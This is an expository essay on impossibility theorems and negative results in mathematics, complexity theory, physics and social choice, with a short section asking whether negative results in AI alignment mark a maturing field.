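# Impossibility theorems and ruled-out approaches as signs of a maturing field

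## What is an impossibility result, and what does it mean to rule an approach out?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object or method of a stated kind can meet a stated set of demands. Physicists call it a no-go theorem. The most famous examples come from mathematics and logic, but researchers have also proved such theorems in physics, economics and computing, and now prove them about artificial intelligence. Impossibility theorems are one kind of negative result. Others include counterexamples that show a method fails and experiments that eliminate a hypothesis. People say they have ruled out an approach when a negative result leads them to abandon it.

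Trisecting an angle is a good first example. Greek geometers wanted to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass, and for about two thousand years nobody found a way. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only those tools works for every angle.

The proof turns geometry into algebra. Rulers draw lines and compasses draw circles, and finding where these cross requires solving at most a quadratic equation. A ruler-and-compass construction is therefore a chain of quadratic equations, each built from the solutions to earlier ones. Wantzel argued that any length constructed this way is a root of an irreducible polynomial (one that does not factor into simpler polynomials with rational coefficients) whose degree is a power of two. An angle of 120° is easy to construct with ruler and compass, but trisecting it requires constructing 40°, and therefore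 the length y = 2 cos 40°, which satisfies y³ − 3y + 1 = 0. This cubic is irreducible because factoring it would require a rational root, and the only candidates, 1 and −1, both fail. Its degree, three, is not a power of two, so 120° cannot be trisected with ruler and compass.

The theorem covers only those two tools. Even with them, some angles can be trisected, including a right angle, since ruler and compass can construct 60° and halve it. In the fourth century, Pappus of Alexandria trisected arbitrary angles by intersecting conic sections, curves such as ellipses and parabolas. The computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2013) add in *No-Go Theorems* that a single mark on the ruler is enough. A way around a theorem is a change of this sort, under which the theorem no longer applies and something useful can be done.

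*Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom* (Lützen, 2011) recounts that the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped reviewing attempts at trisection in 1775, sixty-two years before Wantzel's proof, and that amateurs kept attacking the classical problems long after it. Professionals barely noticed the paper. In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, Lützen (2009) checked the histories and textbooks that should have cited Wantzel and found that hardly any did so before the 1930s.

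### Proving that something does not exist

Lützen thinks that amateurs who keep trying to solve impossible problems often suppose mathematicians call a problem impossible because they gave up on it. A colleague of his used a small puzzle to show circle-squarers the difference between giving up and proving impossibility. The puzzle is to find a whole number whose square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 leave remainders 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A million failed attempts would give only a strong suspicion that no such number exists. But every whole number is either even, of the form 2n, or odd, of the form 2n + 1. The square of an even number is 4n², which leaves remainder 0, and the square of an odd number is 4(n² + n) + 1, which leaves remainder 1. This proves that no whole number works, including those nobody will ever try.

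"There exists no number with this property" is logically equivalent to "for all numbers, the property fails". As Lützen (2019) points out in *The history of mathematical impossibility*, any impossibility theorem can therefore be written as an ordinary universal statement. Mathematicians reserve the negative wording for problems that one would have expected to be solvable.

When a claim contains both "for all" and "there exists", their order affects its meaning. "No construction trisects every angle" means that for every construction, there exists an angle on which it fails. This would be true even if each construction failed on a different angle, and a geometer could then trisect any angle by choosing the right construction for it. Wantzel's argument proves the stronger claim that there exists one angle, 120°, on which all constructions fail. Many theorems about computer programs have only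 the weaker form, in which each program fails on some input and the input may vary with the program.

### From advice to theorem

Pappus declared trisection impossible with ruler and compass and mocked a colleague for trying it, but gave no hint that his claim needed proof. Lützen regards this as typical of the attitude until the nineteenth century, which was that mathematics consisted of solving problems by constructing the answer. A statement that no answer exists counted as a remark about mathematics rather than part of it, and in practice served as advice not to waste time. John Wallis, unimpressed by some of Fermat's negative theorems, wrote in 1657 that it was "easy to think of innumerable negative determinations of this sort". In 1801 Gauss worked out which regular polygons can be constructed with ruler and compass. He published the constructions in full but left out the proof that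 the others are impossible, citing lack of space, and mentioned the impossibility only to save readers the trouble of trying.

Mathematicians had long looked for a formula, built from arithmetic and roots, that solves every equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proposed asking first whether such a formula exists. That question always has an answer, and a "no" is something to prove like any other result. By 1900 David Hilbert counted impossibility proofs as full solutions, and held that every mathematical problem must end either in a solution or in a proof that there is none. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing later refuted that belief with impossibility theorems.

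It is debatable how much this change of attitude explains Wantzel's obscurity. Lützen gives it the most weight, but also notes that Wantzel was little known and that many readers believed someone had already settled the matter. Ferdinand Lindemann's 1882 proof that ruler and compass cannot square the circle won immediate recognition, which fits the idea that attitudes had changed by then. But the recognition may also be due to the problem's fame, since squaring the circle had always been the most celebrated of the classical problems.

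Even after mathematicians accepted that a construction can be proved impossible, they found it hard to accept that a proof can be too. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described a curved surface on which all of Euclid's axioms hold except the one about parallel lines. This opened the way to showing that the parallel axiom can't be derived from the others, though Beltrami took a while to draw that conclusion. Some of his contemporaries concluded nearly the opposite, that Euclid's geometry was the only correct one, because the surface sits inside ordinary Euclidean space.

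### Four kinds of negative result

Trisection is an example of the most familiar kind of impossibility result, a theorem that a goal cannot be reached under stated assumptions. Because the result depends on those assumptions, such theorems "often serve to bring out key loopholes in common arguments", according to the entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work on mathematics and physics. The next section covers physicists' experience with those loopholes.

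A lower bound sets a minimum on the resources, usually time or memory, needed to reach a goal that is still achievable. Take a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. Choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over every possible choice. The total is the permanent of the table. If half of the products carry a minus sign, according to a fixed rule, the total is the determinant, which computers calculate quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the permanent has no comparably fast method, at least for calculations made of additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must outgrow every polynomial in n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog of the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the bound as 2 to the power of some constant times (log n)^(4/3).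 The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so the minimum number of steps is still unknown. For a table with 1,024 rows, and with the unknown constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound is about three million steps, while 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

A proved bound is different from the observation that nobody has found a faster method, as events in 2026 showed. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving three of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed positive c. The hypothesis looked safe because years of attempts had failed to beat this bound, and researchers derived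 lower bounds for many other problems from it. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats it. The derived bounds may still be true, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but the argument for them no longer holds.

Barrier results rule out methods of proof, and Lipton and Regan give their general form as "You cannot do X by an argument of type Y." Such a result leaves open whether X is true. One example involves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. It says that one can always get from any corner of a polytope to any other along the edges in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the dimension and the number of flat sides. In 2010 Gil Kalai led an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture and did neither. In July 2026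 Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, ruled out proofs that rely on one well-studied family of routes, the coherent monotone paths. Their result was consistent with the conjecture being true but needing a different kind of proof, and also with it being false. In November OpenAI disproved the conjecture, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*.

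The remaining kind is empirical elimination, in which measurements rule out a hypothesis. John Bell proved that if particles carry hidden properties that fix their behaviour in advance, and if nothing done to one particle instantly affects a distant one, then measurements on separated pairs must stay within a numerical limit. The proof alone didn't rule out the hypothesis, but experimenters then measured such pairs and found results beyond the limit. Those results contradicted a definite prediction of the hypothesis, which is stronger evidence against it than a failure to find hidden properties would be.

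But an experiment rules out an approach only to the extent that it excludes other explanations of its results. Early detectors missed many particles, so a defender could suppose that the missing ones would have brought the results back within the limit. An experiment with ions in 2001 closed that loophole, but its two measurements took place too close together to exclude a signal between them. Experiments in 2015 closed both loopholes at once. The results also rule out less than people often assume. Lipton and Regan remark that they leave open Bohmian mechanics, a hidden-variable theory in which distant particles do affect one another.

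### The worst case and the ordinary case

The Hirsch conjecture mattered outside geometry because of linear programming, which means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when the costs and constraints are all linear. The permitted plans form a many-dimensional solid, and the simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner. If some solids have corners that no short path along the edges connects, then no version of the method that stays on the edges can be fast on every problem.

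This is a worst-case result, so one bad case is enough to prove it, whatever happens in ordinary cases. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts thinks its practical relevance is limited. The smallest bad example in the proof has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI model. Working software also doesn't keep strictly to the edges, but shifts the constraints slightly as it runs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. Theory had long been too pessimistic about the simplex method. In the abstract of a talk a few months earlier, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) described the method as much faster than theory can explain.

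A positive result about the worst case can be just as remote from practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm that overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to be faster than that.

A typical-case result concerns most inputs, or the average over them, so it needs an assumption about which inputs occur. A worst-case guarantee is harder to prove than a typical-case one because it must hold for every input, but a worst-case impossibility result is easier to prove because a single bad input is enough. Whether that input matters in practice depends on who picks the inputs. A delivery company can ignore a bad case that never arises, but a bank has to plan for bad cases if its opponents search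 for them.

### The question about alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. A system can fall short because it learned a goal nobody meant to give it, or because the people involved failed to state or agree on what they wanted.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty impossibility claims they considered relevant to AI, from Gödel's theorems to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They say that several of these, including Goodhart's law, have no proof. They also treat safety as a matter of worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary, the setting where impossibility is easiest to establish. They are nonetheless enthusiastic about such results, and recommend that safety research start from the limits of AI and work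 inwards.

A long list of things that cannot be done can be a sign that a field is maturing. To prove where its limits lie, a field has to state its goals precisely, and the proof lets researchers stop working on approaches that cannot succeed. But negative results may also accumulate because researchers have run out of ideas. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences told people to stop trying to trisect angles, mainly because it had received too many submissions. Wantzel told them the same in 1837, but he had a proof, made with algebra that was also solving other problems. The question for alignment is whether its negative results are more like Wantzel's proof or the Academy's decision.

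## Why have physicists found ways around theorems that seemed final?

Nobody expects Wantzel's theorem to be overturned, but some no-go theorems in physics have proved less final. At least twice in the twentieth century, a theorem discouraged physicists from a line of research, and other physicists then did what it had seemed to forbid. Both proofs were mathematically correct, but each relied on an assumption that did not have to hold, and in one case nobody had written that assumption down.

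### Five things that cannot all hold

In *No-Go Theorems: What Are They Good For?* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti describes a no-go result as a contradiction among five things. The first three are the goal, the physical assumptions (such as the conservation of energy) and the mathematical structure that represents those assumptions. The fourth is the framework in which the proof is set, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model. The fifth is background physics, meaning well-supported facts that the proof doesn't use but that its conclusion may contradict.

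The theorem shows only that the goal and the other items on the list cannot all hold. Physicists usually conclude that the goal is impossible. This is understandable, since nobody has achieved it and the other items look like established physics.

Dardashti draws five lessons about no-go theorems. They have more parts than physicists usually state. The proof alone does not settle which part to give up. Two people can therefore accept the same proof and reasonably draw different conclusions, because they trust different parts. The mathematical structure deserves more attention, since experiments can show that a structure is too poor to describe something without ruling out every richer one. Finally, no-go theorems are, at first, best read as "go theorems", or guides to what to try next.

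### Symmetries that would not mix

Dardashti's main case comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Spacetime symmetries include shifts in space and time, rotations, and boosts (changes of velocity), which together form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries change the kind of particle. In 1932 Werner Heisenberg treated the proton and the neutron as two states of one particle, because the strong nuclear force acts on both alike. Swapping the two is an internal symmetry.

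Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Physicists can always combine internal and spacetime symmetries so that every internal operation commutes with every spacetime one. They call this combination trivial because neither kind of symmetry affects the other. In the early 1960s they wanted a non-trivial combination, for two reasons.

One reason was that the neutron is about 0.14 per cent heavier than the proton. Let P stand for the operators that generate shifts in space and time. Applying P² to a particle's state gives its mass squared. Let I be the operation that turns a neutron into a proton. If I commutes with P, then P²I = IP², so applying P² to the proton gives the neutron's mass squared, and the two particles must have the same mass. If I and P did not commute, the masses could differ.

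The other reason was unification. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had sorted the many newly discovered particles into families, but each family contained only particles with the same spin (a particle's built-in angular momentum). In 1964 a larger symmetry, SU(6), combined a family of eight particles with two spin states each and a family of ten with four each into a single family of 56 states. But SU(6) did not account for relativity, and attempts at a relativistic version failed.

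That same year William McGlinn proved a theorem that explained part of the trouble. He assumed that the combined symmetry contains only spacetime and internal operations, and that the internal ones commute with rotations and boosts. It follows that the internal operations also commute with shifts, so the combination is trivial.

The argument uses the commutator of an internal operation I and a shift P, IP − PI, which measures how far the two are from commuting. Rotations and boosts turn shifts into one another and leave I unchanged, so they act on the commutator just as they act on P. Only the shifts behave this way in the combined symmetry, so the commutator must be some number times P. In the internal symmetries McGlinn considered, every operation is a combination of commutators of other internal operations. The number for any such commutator is zero because numbers commute, so IP − PI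 = 0 for every internal operation.

McGlinn's first assumption was stringent, and in 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh replaced it. He allowed any larger symmetry that contains the Poincaré group, as long as a finite number of basic operations generate it, and found four cases. One reduces to McGlinn's trivial combination. The other three mathematically allow mixing, but O'Raifeartaigh rejected them on physical grounds. One, for example, needs shifts in more than four dimensions. In Dardashti's terms, these cases achieve the goal but conflict with background physics. The theorem also directly ruled out the first hope. As *Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra* states the result, all the particles in a family of this kind have the same mass.

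Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed the restriction to finitely many operations in 1967. They also moved from pure mathematics to scattering theory, where the central object is the S-matrix. It gives the amplitude, a number whose squared size yields the probability, for each way that a collision can turn out. Their theorem has five numbered conditions:

1. The symmetries of the S-matrix include the Poincaré group.
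2. All particles have positive energy, and below any given mass there are only finitely many types.
3. When two particles bounce off each other, the amplitude is an analytic (very smooth) function of the energy and the angle.
4. At almost all energies, any two particles do scatter.
5. One can write the operations that generate the symmetries as integrals over momentum of a certain general form.

Under these conditions only the trivial combination is possible. Roughly, a new symmetry tied to spacetime would bring a new conservation law involving the particles' momenta. In a two-particle collision, conservation of energy and momentum already fixes everything except the angle at which the particles leave. Another such law would allow only certain angles. The scattering amplitude would be zero at all other angles, and an analytic function that is zero over a whole range is zero everywhere. The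 particles would then never scatter, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Coleman and Mandula called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that better analysts would weaken it. They defended the third by saying that most physicists believed it held in the real world, which Dardashti thinks needs more discussion. Even so, the theorem ended most work on the problem. Pelc and Horwitz (1996), in *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension*, write that it destroyed the hope of describing the full variety of particles through symmetry.

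### A richer algebra

Between 1971 and 1974 three groups produced non-trivial combinations anyway. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow were looking for a higher symmetry that might explain why the weak nuclear force acts differently on left- and right-handed particles. Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov wanted to explain why the neutrino, as physicists then believed, had no mass. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional construction from string theory to four dimensions. None of the groups set out to evade the Coleman-Mandula theorem, and none cited it in their original papers. Wess and Zumino noticed the apparent conflict later and dealt with it in a footnote.

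All three had dropped an assumption that is not on the numbered list. Coleman and Mandula described symmetries with a Lie algebra, in which any two operations A and B combine through the commutator AB − BA. All three instead used a graded Lie algebra, which has even and odd operations, and two odd ones combine through AB + BA. Odd operations turn bosons, particles with whole-number spin, into fermions, whose spin is a whole number plus a half. Combining two odd operations can give a shift in space and time, so the new operations and the spacetime symmetries belong to one structure. Physicists call the result supersymmetry.

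Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the 1950s, so the tool existed before the theorem. The lecture notes *Beyond the Standard Model Lectures* (2016) describe the restriction to even operations as an implicit axiom and remark that no-go theorems usually have a loophole. *Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra* calls the same restriction "absolutely natural" for 1967.

The listed conditions also offered a way around the theorem, because they exclude a world in which all particles are massless. In such a world, the larger conformal group, which includes changes of scale, can replace the Poincaré group. *Basic introduction to higher-spin theories* (2022) spells out a further, unnumbered assumption that a symmetry acts on a group of particles by acting on each one separately. Physicists are still widening the algebra, and *Novel possible symmetries of S-matrix* (2025) considers gradings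 with more than two kinds of operation.

Coleman and Mandula's theorem still holds in supersymmetry, because the even operations of a graded algebra form an ordinary Lie algebra, to which the theorem applies. Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius soon used the same ideas to prove that only a narrow range of supersymmetries is possible. They found that the odd operations commute with shifts. By the calculation given above for the neutron and proton, the particles that an exact supersymmetry connects must then have equal masses, so it could not explain the mass difference that had started the search. Protons and neutrons differ in mass because they consist of different quarks. Dardashti (2016), in *Challenging Scientific Methodology*, counted supersymmetry among the theories that physicists had defended for decades without empirical support.

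### Von Neumann's proof

The second case is older and concerns quantum mechanics, which usually predicts only the odds of each measurement result. If particles carry properties that the theory leaves out, called hidden variables, those odds only reflect our ignorance of them, just as the odds for molecules in a gas reflect our ignorance of their exact motions. In his 1932 book on the mathematics of quantum theory, John von Neumann gave a proof that many physicists thought ruled out hidden variables.

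Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions of von Neumann's argument against hidden variables. First, every measurable quantity has an average over a large collection of similar systems. Second, the average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even when no experiment can measure R and S together. Third, each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, the mathematical object that represents it in quantum mechanics. Fourth, the operator for R + S is the sum of the operators for R and S. Von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages from these assumptions, and the formula implies that no collection of systems gives the same result every time for every quantity. If hidden variables existed, particles with the same hidden-variable values would form such a collection.

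The problem is the second assumption, that averages add. Measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions, x and y, always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Measuring the quantity whose operator is the sum of the two spin operators requires a third experiment, with the magnet turned to 45 degrees, and gives +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). If many particles are prepared with their spins along x, the x measurement always gives +1, and the y measurement gives +1 and −1 equally often, for an average of 0. The third measurement gives +1.41 about 85 per cent of the time and −1.41 otherwise, for an average of 1, which is the sum of the other two averages, as quantum mechanics requires.

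If hidden variables fix all three results for a single particle, its "average" for each quantity is the value it has. Von Neumann's assumption would then require two numbers, each +1 or −1, to add up to +1.41 or −1.41, which is impossible. But experiments support the assumption only for averages over many particles, so a hidden-variable theory must reproduce it for those averages but not for each particle.

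The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She had sent an earlier version to Paul Dirac and others in 1933. According to *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018), Niels Bohr and Heisenberg read it and took it seriously, and their younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker conceded to her that the formalism alone could not exclude hidden variables. Her published criticism had little effect. It appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and her summary for a scientific journal left von Neumann out. She also argued, on philosophical grounds, that nobody needed to look for hidden variables.

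In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, reviving an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in the 1920s. In it, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The theory reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. Bohm saw why von Neumann's theorem did not rule it out. In his theory, the result of a momentum measurement depends on the apparatus as well as the particle, so it does not reveal a momentum the particle already had. For instance, a particle at rest in a closed box can give a non-zero result when someone measures its momentum, because the measurement changes the guiding wave.

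John Bell read Bohm's papers and concluded that the proof had to be flawed. *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell, 1966) identified the same assumption Hermann had found, though Bell did not know of her work. It also gave a small model of a single spin in which one extra number, spread evenly between −½ and ½, determines every result, and the averages match quantum mechanics exactly.

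Whether von Neumann made a mistake is still disputed. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that when R and S cannot be measured together, the additivity of averages is von Neumann's definition of R + S rather than an assumption about it, so it cannot be false. In a hidden-variable theory, the link between quantities and operators then fails. On this reading, von Neumann proved the useful result that measurements in such a theory cannot simply reveal pre-existing values of the quantities that quantum operators represent. Bohm's theory has this feature. Dieks agrees, and points out that von Neumann himself thought it an exaggeration to say that his proof had done away with causality. Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines the sum through the operators, so additivity is an extra assumption and the obvious one to drop.

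The two readings exclude the same theories. Additivity and the operator rule for sums cannot both hold for individual hidden states, and the dispute is over which to reject. That is Dardashti's second lesson, and eight decades of debate have not changed the mathematics. How broadly physicists read the result did matter in practice. Dieks thinks the leading physicists understood its limits, but some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. De Broglie admitted after Bohm's papers that he had overrated the theorem's scope for years. As late as 1963, Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron called it a "rather decisive answer".

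### What Bell did differently

Bell also examined a stronger argument against hidden variables, based on a theorem by Andrew Gleason. It requires averages to add only for quantities that one experiment can measure together, and it applies to any system more complex than a single two-valued spin. Bell rejected this argument too, because it relies on the unstated premise that the result of measuring one quantity doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. "The danger in fact was not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions", he wrote. Measuring a different set of quantities requires a different apparatus, which may change the result.

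There is one situation in which the premise looks reasonable, which is when the other measurement takes place far away. Bohm's theory violates it even then, since moving a distant magnet can change a particle's path. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen paradox*, proved that it must. (He wrote the 1966 paper first, but it came out later.)

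A later version of the argument takes a few lines. Two particles fly apart, and an experimenter at each end chooses between two measurements, each with the result +1 or −1. Call the results that the hidden variables fix A or A′ on one side and B or B′ on the other. Then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs lies between those values. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of 2√2, about 2.83, for suitable measurements.

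Bell's proof assumes locality, meaning that the choice made at the far end does not affect the result at the near end, so the same A appears in AB and in AB′. It also assumes that the particles do not carry information about which measurements the experimenters will choose, so all four averages come from the same mixture of hidden variables. A physicist who dislikes the conclusion can deny one of these assumptions. Bohm's theory denies locality, as Bell knew from the start. Jon Jarrett later split Bell's mathematical condition into two weaker ones, so that physicists can give up either and keep the other.

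Laudisa (2014), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, counts it as a strength that Bell required only locality of the hypothetical deeper theory. Von Neumann's additivity rule lacked the independent motivation that locality has. Bell's assumptions also differ from von Neumann's in that experimenters could test them jointly, as the previous section described. Nobody has tested locality by itself, so the results show that at least one of Bell's assumptions is false, but not which one.

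Even the relevance of Bell's theorem depends on one's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the world is local learns a great deal from it. But an engineer who wants a classical machine to imitate the quantum statistics can let its parts exchange signals. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, concludes that certain no-go theorems have no force for this practical purpose.

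### Do most no-go theorems fall?

Dardashti also supports his conclusion with historical examples. Besides the two cases above, he cites a 1981 proof by Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya that computer simulations on a grid of points, or lattice, cannot reproduce particles such as neutrinos, which behave differently from their mirror images. The grid always produces unwanted mirror-image partners. In the early 1990s David Kaplan and Yigal Shamir got around this by adding an extra dimension to the grid, which puts the wanted particles at one edge and their partners at the other. Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten proved in 1980 that the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, cannot be a composite particle in a relativistic quantum field theory. Physicists now have several kinds of theory to which that result does not apply, including string theory. Dardashti suggests that physicists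 may find ways around current no-go theorems too.

Four cases are weak evidence for a general pattern, and they are not a random sample, because historians have more to write about when someone evades a theorem than when it holds. The second law of thermodynamics, which forbids an engine whose only effect is to turn heat from a single source into work, has held even though people have had strong motives to break it. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that would violate the law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Physicists eventually worked out that the being must record what it sees, and that erasing the record produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removes. The comparison is imperfect, since the second law rests on experience and statistics as much as on proof.

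The no-cloning theorem, which Dieks and others discovered in 1982, is a better comparison because it is a theorem in the strict sense. Suppose a machine copies the quantum state 0 into 00 and the state 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's effect on a sum of states is the sum of its effects on each, and it turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. A true copy would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, so no machine can copy every state. The proof needs little beyond linearity, which is built into all the successful predictions of quantum mechanics, and there is no richer algebra to replace linearity.

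Yet the no-cloning theorem also supports part of what Dardashti says. Ordinary computers protect data by copying it, so the theorem's ban on copying unknown quantum states seemed to imply that quantum computers could not correct their errors. In 1995 Peter Shor showed how to spread one quantum state over nine particles, without copying it, so that an error in any one of them could be repaired. His method left the theorem intact but showed that error correction does not require copying.

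In these cases, theorems hold up when every assumption has independent support, and give way when an assumption was there mainly because the mathematics was familiar or convenient. Dardashti allows for this with the words "at first", since the case for impossibility grows if physicists try the alternatives and all of them fail. But he also says that concluding a goal is impossible would require certainty about everything else on the list. That is too strict as practical advice, since an investor can turn down a perpetual-motion machine without being certain of thermodynamics.

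The fifth lesson also fits his main example poorly, because the discoverers of supersymmetry did not use the Coleman–Mandula theorem as a guide to what to try. Bell is the better example. He studied how von Neumann's proof failed, saw what was peculiar about Bohm's theory, and asked a new question about that peculiarity. The work from McGlinn to O'Raifeartaigh to Coleman and Mandula progressed in a similar way, with each weakening a predecessor's assumptions, although all three arrived at further impossibility results.

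Laudisa doubts that proving such theorems is a good use of effort. He complains of "a true industry" of negative results about quantum mechanics, and thinks it lets researchers postpone the harder job of saying what sorts of things exist if the theory is true. One of his examples is Anthony Leggett's 2003 theorem. Leggett allowed distant influences but assumed that each photon has a definite polarisation before anyone measures it, and derived a limit that experiments violated in 2007. Some physicists concluded that realism itself was in trouble. Laudisa replies that quantum mechanics gives no reason to expect definite polarisations, and that Bohm's theory, the one serious hidden-variable theory available, doesn't have the kind of pre-existing properties that Leggett assumed, so the theorem excludes theories that hardly anyone had a reason to want.

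This complaint is fair to make about Leggett's theorem but weaker against no-go theorems in general, since Laudisa himself exempts Bell's. The history of von Neumann's proof does support Laudisa's preference for constructive work. Hermann made the right objection in 1935, but it changed very little. Seventeen years later Bohm produced a theory that worked, which led Bell to examine what the proof had assumed.

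## What did Arrow's theorem do to the study of collective choice?

Economics has its own no-go theorem, which grew out of a puzzle about majority voting. Suppose three people must choose among options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If they vote on one pair at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

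Condorcet and later writers, including Lewis Carroll, studied particular voting methods and their faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow instead started in 1950 from properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them, much as Abel had asked whether a formula for fifth-degree equations exists.

### Five conditions that conflict

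Arrow considered methods that combine everyone's rankings of the options into a single group ranking. He wanted a method to work whatever rankings people hold, and to produce a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree. No one person should get their way regardless of what the others want. Finally, the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

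To state this precisely, let f be the function that turns a list of individual rankings, which may contain ties, into a group ranking R. The conditions are:

1. Unrestricted domain: f accepts every possible list of rankings.
2. Social ordering: R compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
3. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, then R puts x strictly above y.
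4. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences R follows for every pair of options and every list of rankings.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter compares x and y the same way in two lists, then R compares x and y the same way for both.

Arrow proved that no f meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters, with at least two. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition.

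D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a short proof of the theorem that leaves out ties. With three voters, independence requires a method to rank each pair of options using only the voters' preferences between those two. If all three voters agree, the Pareto condition makes their shared preference the result. Otherwise one voter disagrees with the other two, so the result depends on which voters can win alone.

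A voter who can win alone on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose voter 1 can put A above B against the other two voters. If voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C and the others rank them B, C, A, the group ranking has A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity. It must then have A above C, although only voter 1 wants that. Similar steps cover the other pairs. Three voters and three options allow 6²¹⁶ conceivable methods, a number with 169 digits, and this reasoning rules out all but eight of them.

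If no voter can win alone, the method is majority rule, and Condorcet's rankings produce a cycle. If exactly one voter can win alone, that voter wins every time, with or without an ally, and is a dictator. If at least two voters can win alone, say voters 2 and 3, suppose voter 1 ranks C, B, A, voter 2 ranks B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks C, A, B. Voter 3 alone wants A above B and wins, and voter 2 alone wants B above C and wins. Everyone wants C above A, so the result is again a cycle.

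For larger electorates, D'Antoni takes a group that can win against everyone else but has no smaller part that can. If the group has two or more members, he splits it in two. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks C, A, B, and everyone outside the group ranks B, C, A. The whole group puts A above B. Only the second part opposes B over C, only the first opposes C over A, and neither can win alone. These are Condorcet's rankings, held by groups instead of individuals. If the winning group is a single voter, an argument like the one for voters 2 and 3 shows that this voter is a dictator.

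This makes Arrow's theorem a worst-case result. Every non-dictatorial method that meets the Pareto and independence conditions produces a cycle for some list of rankings, but the list can differ between methods, and the theorem does not establish how often such lists occur.

### What each way around costs

Arrow's theorem was discouraging at first. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recalls William Baumol's 1965 remark that statements about welfare economics, the study of whether a society is better or worse off, had begun to resemble obituary notices. But because Arrow had stated his conditions explicitly, others could relax them one at a time.

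One way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences that a method must handle. Suppose A, B and C are a low, a medium and a high budget. The third voter ranks them C, A, B, and it would be odd to like the high budget best and the medium one least. If that ranking becomes C, B, A, the cycle disappears. B beats both A and C by two to one, C beats A, and the group ranking is B, C, A.

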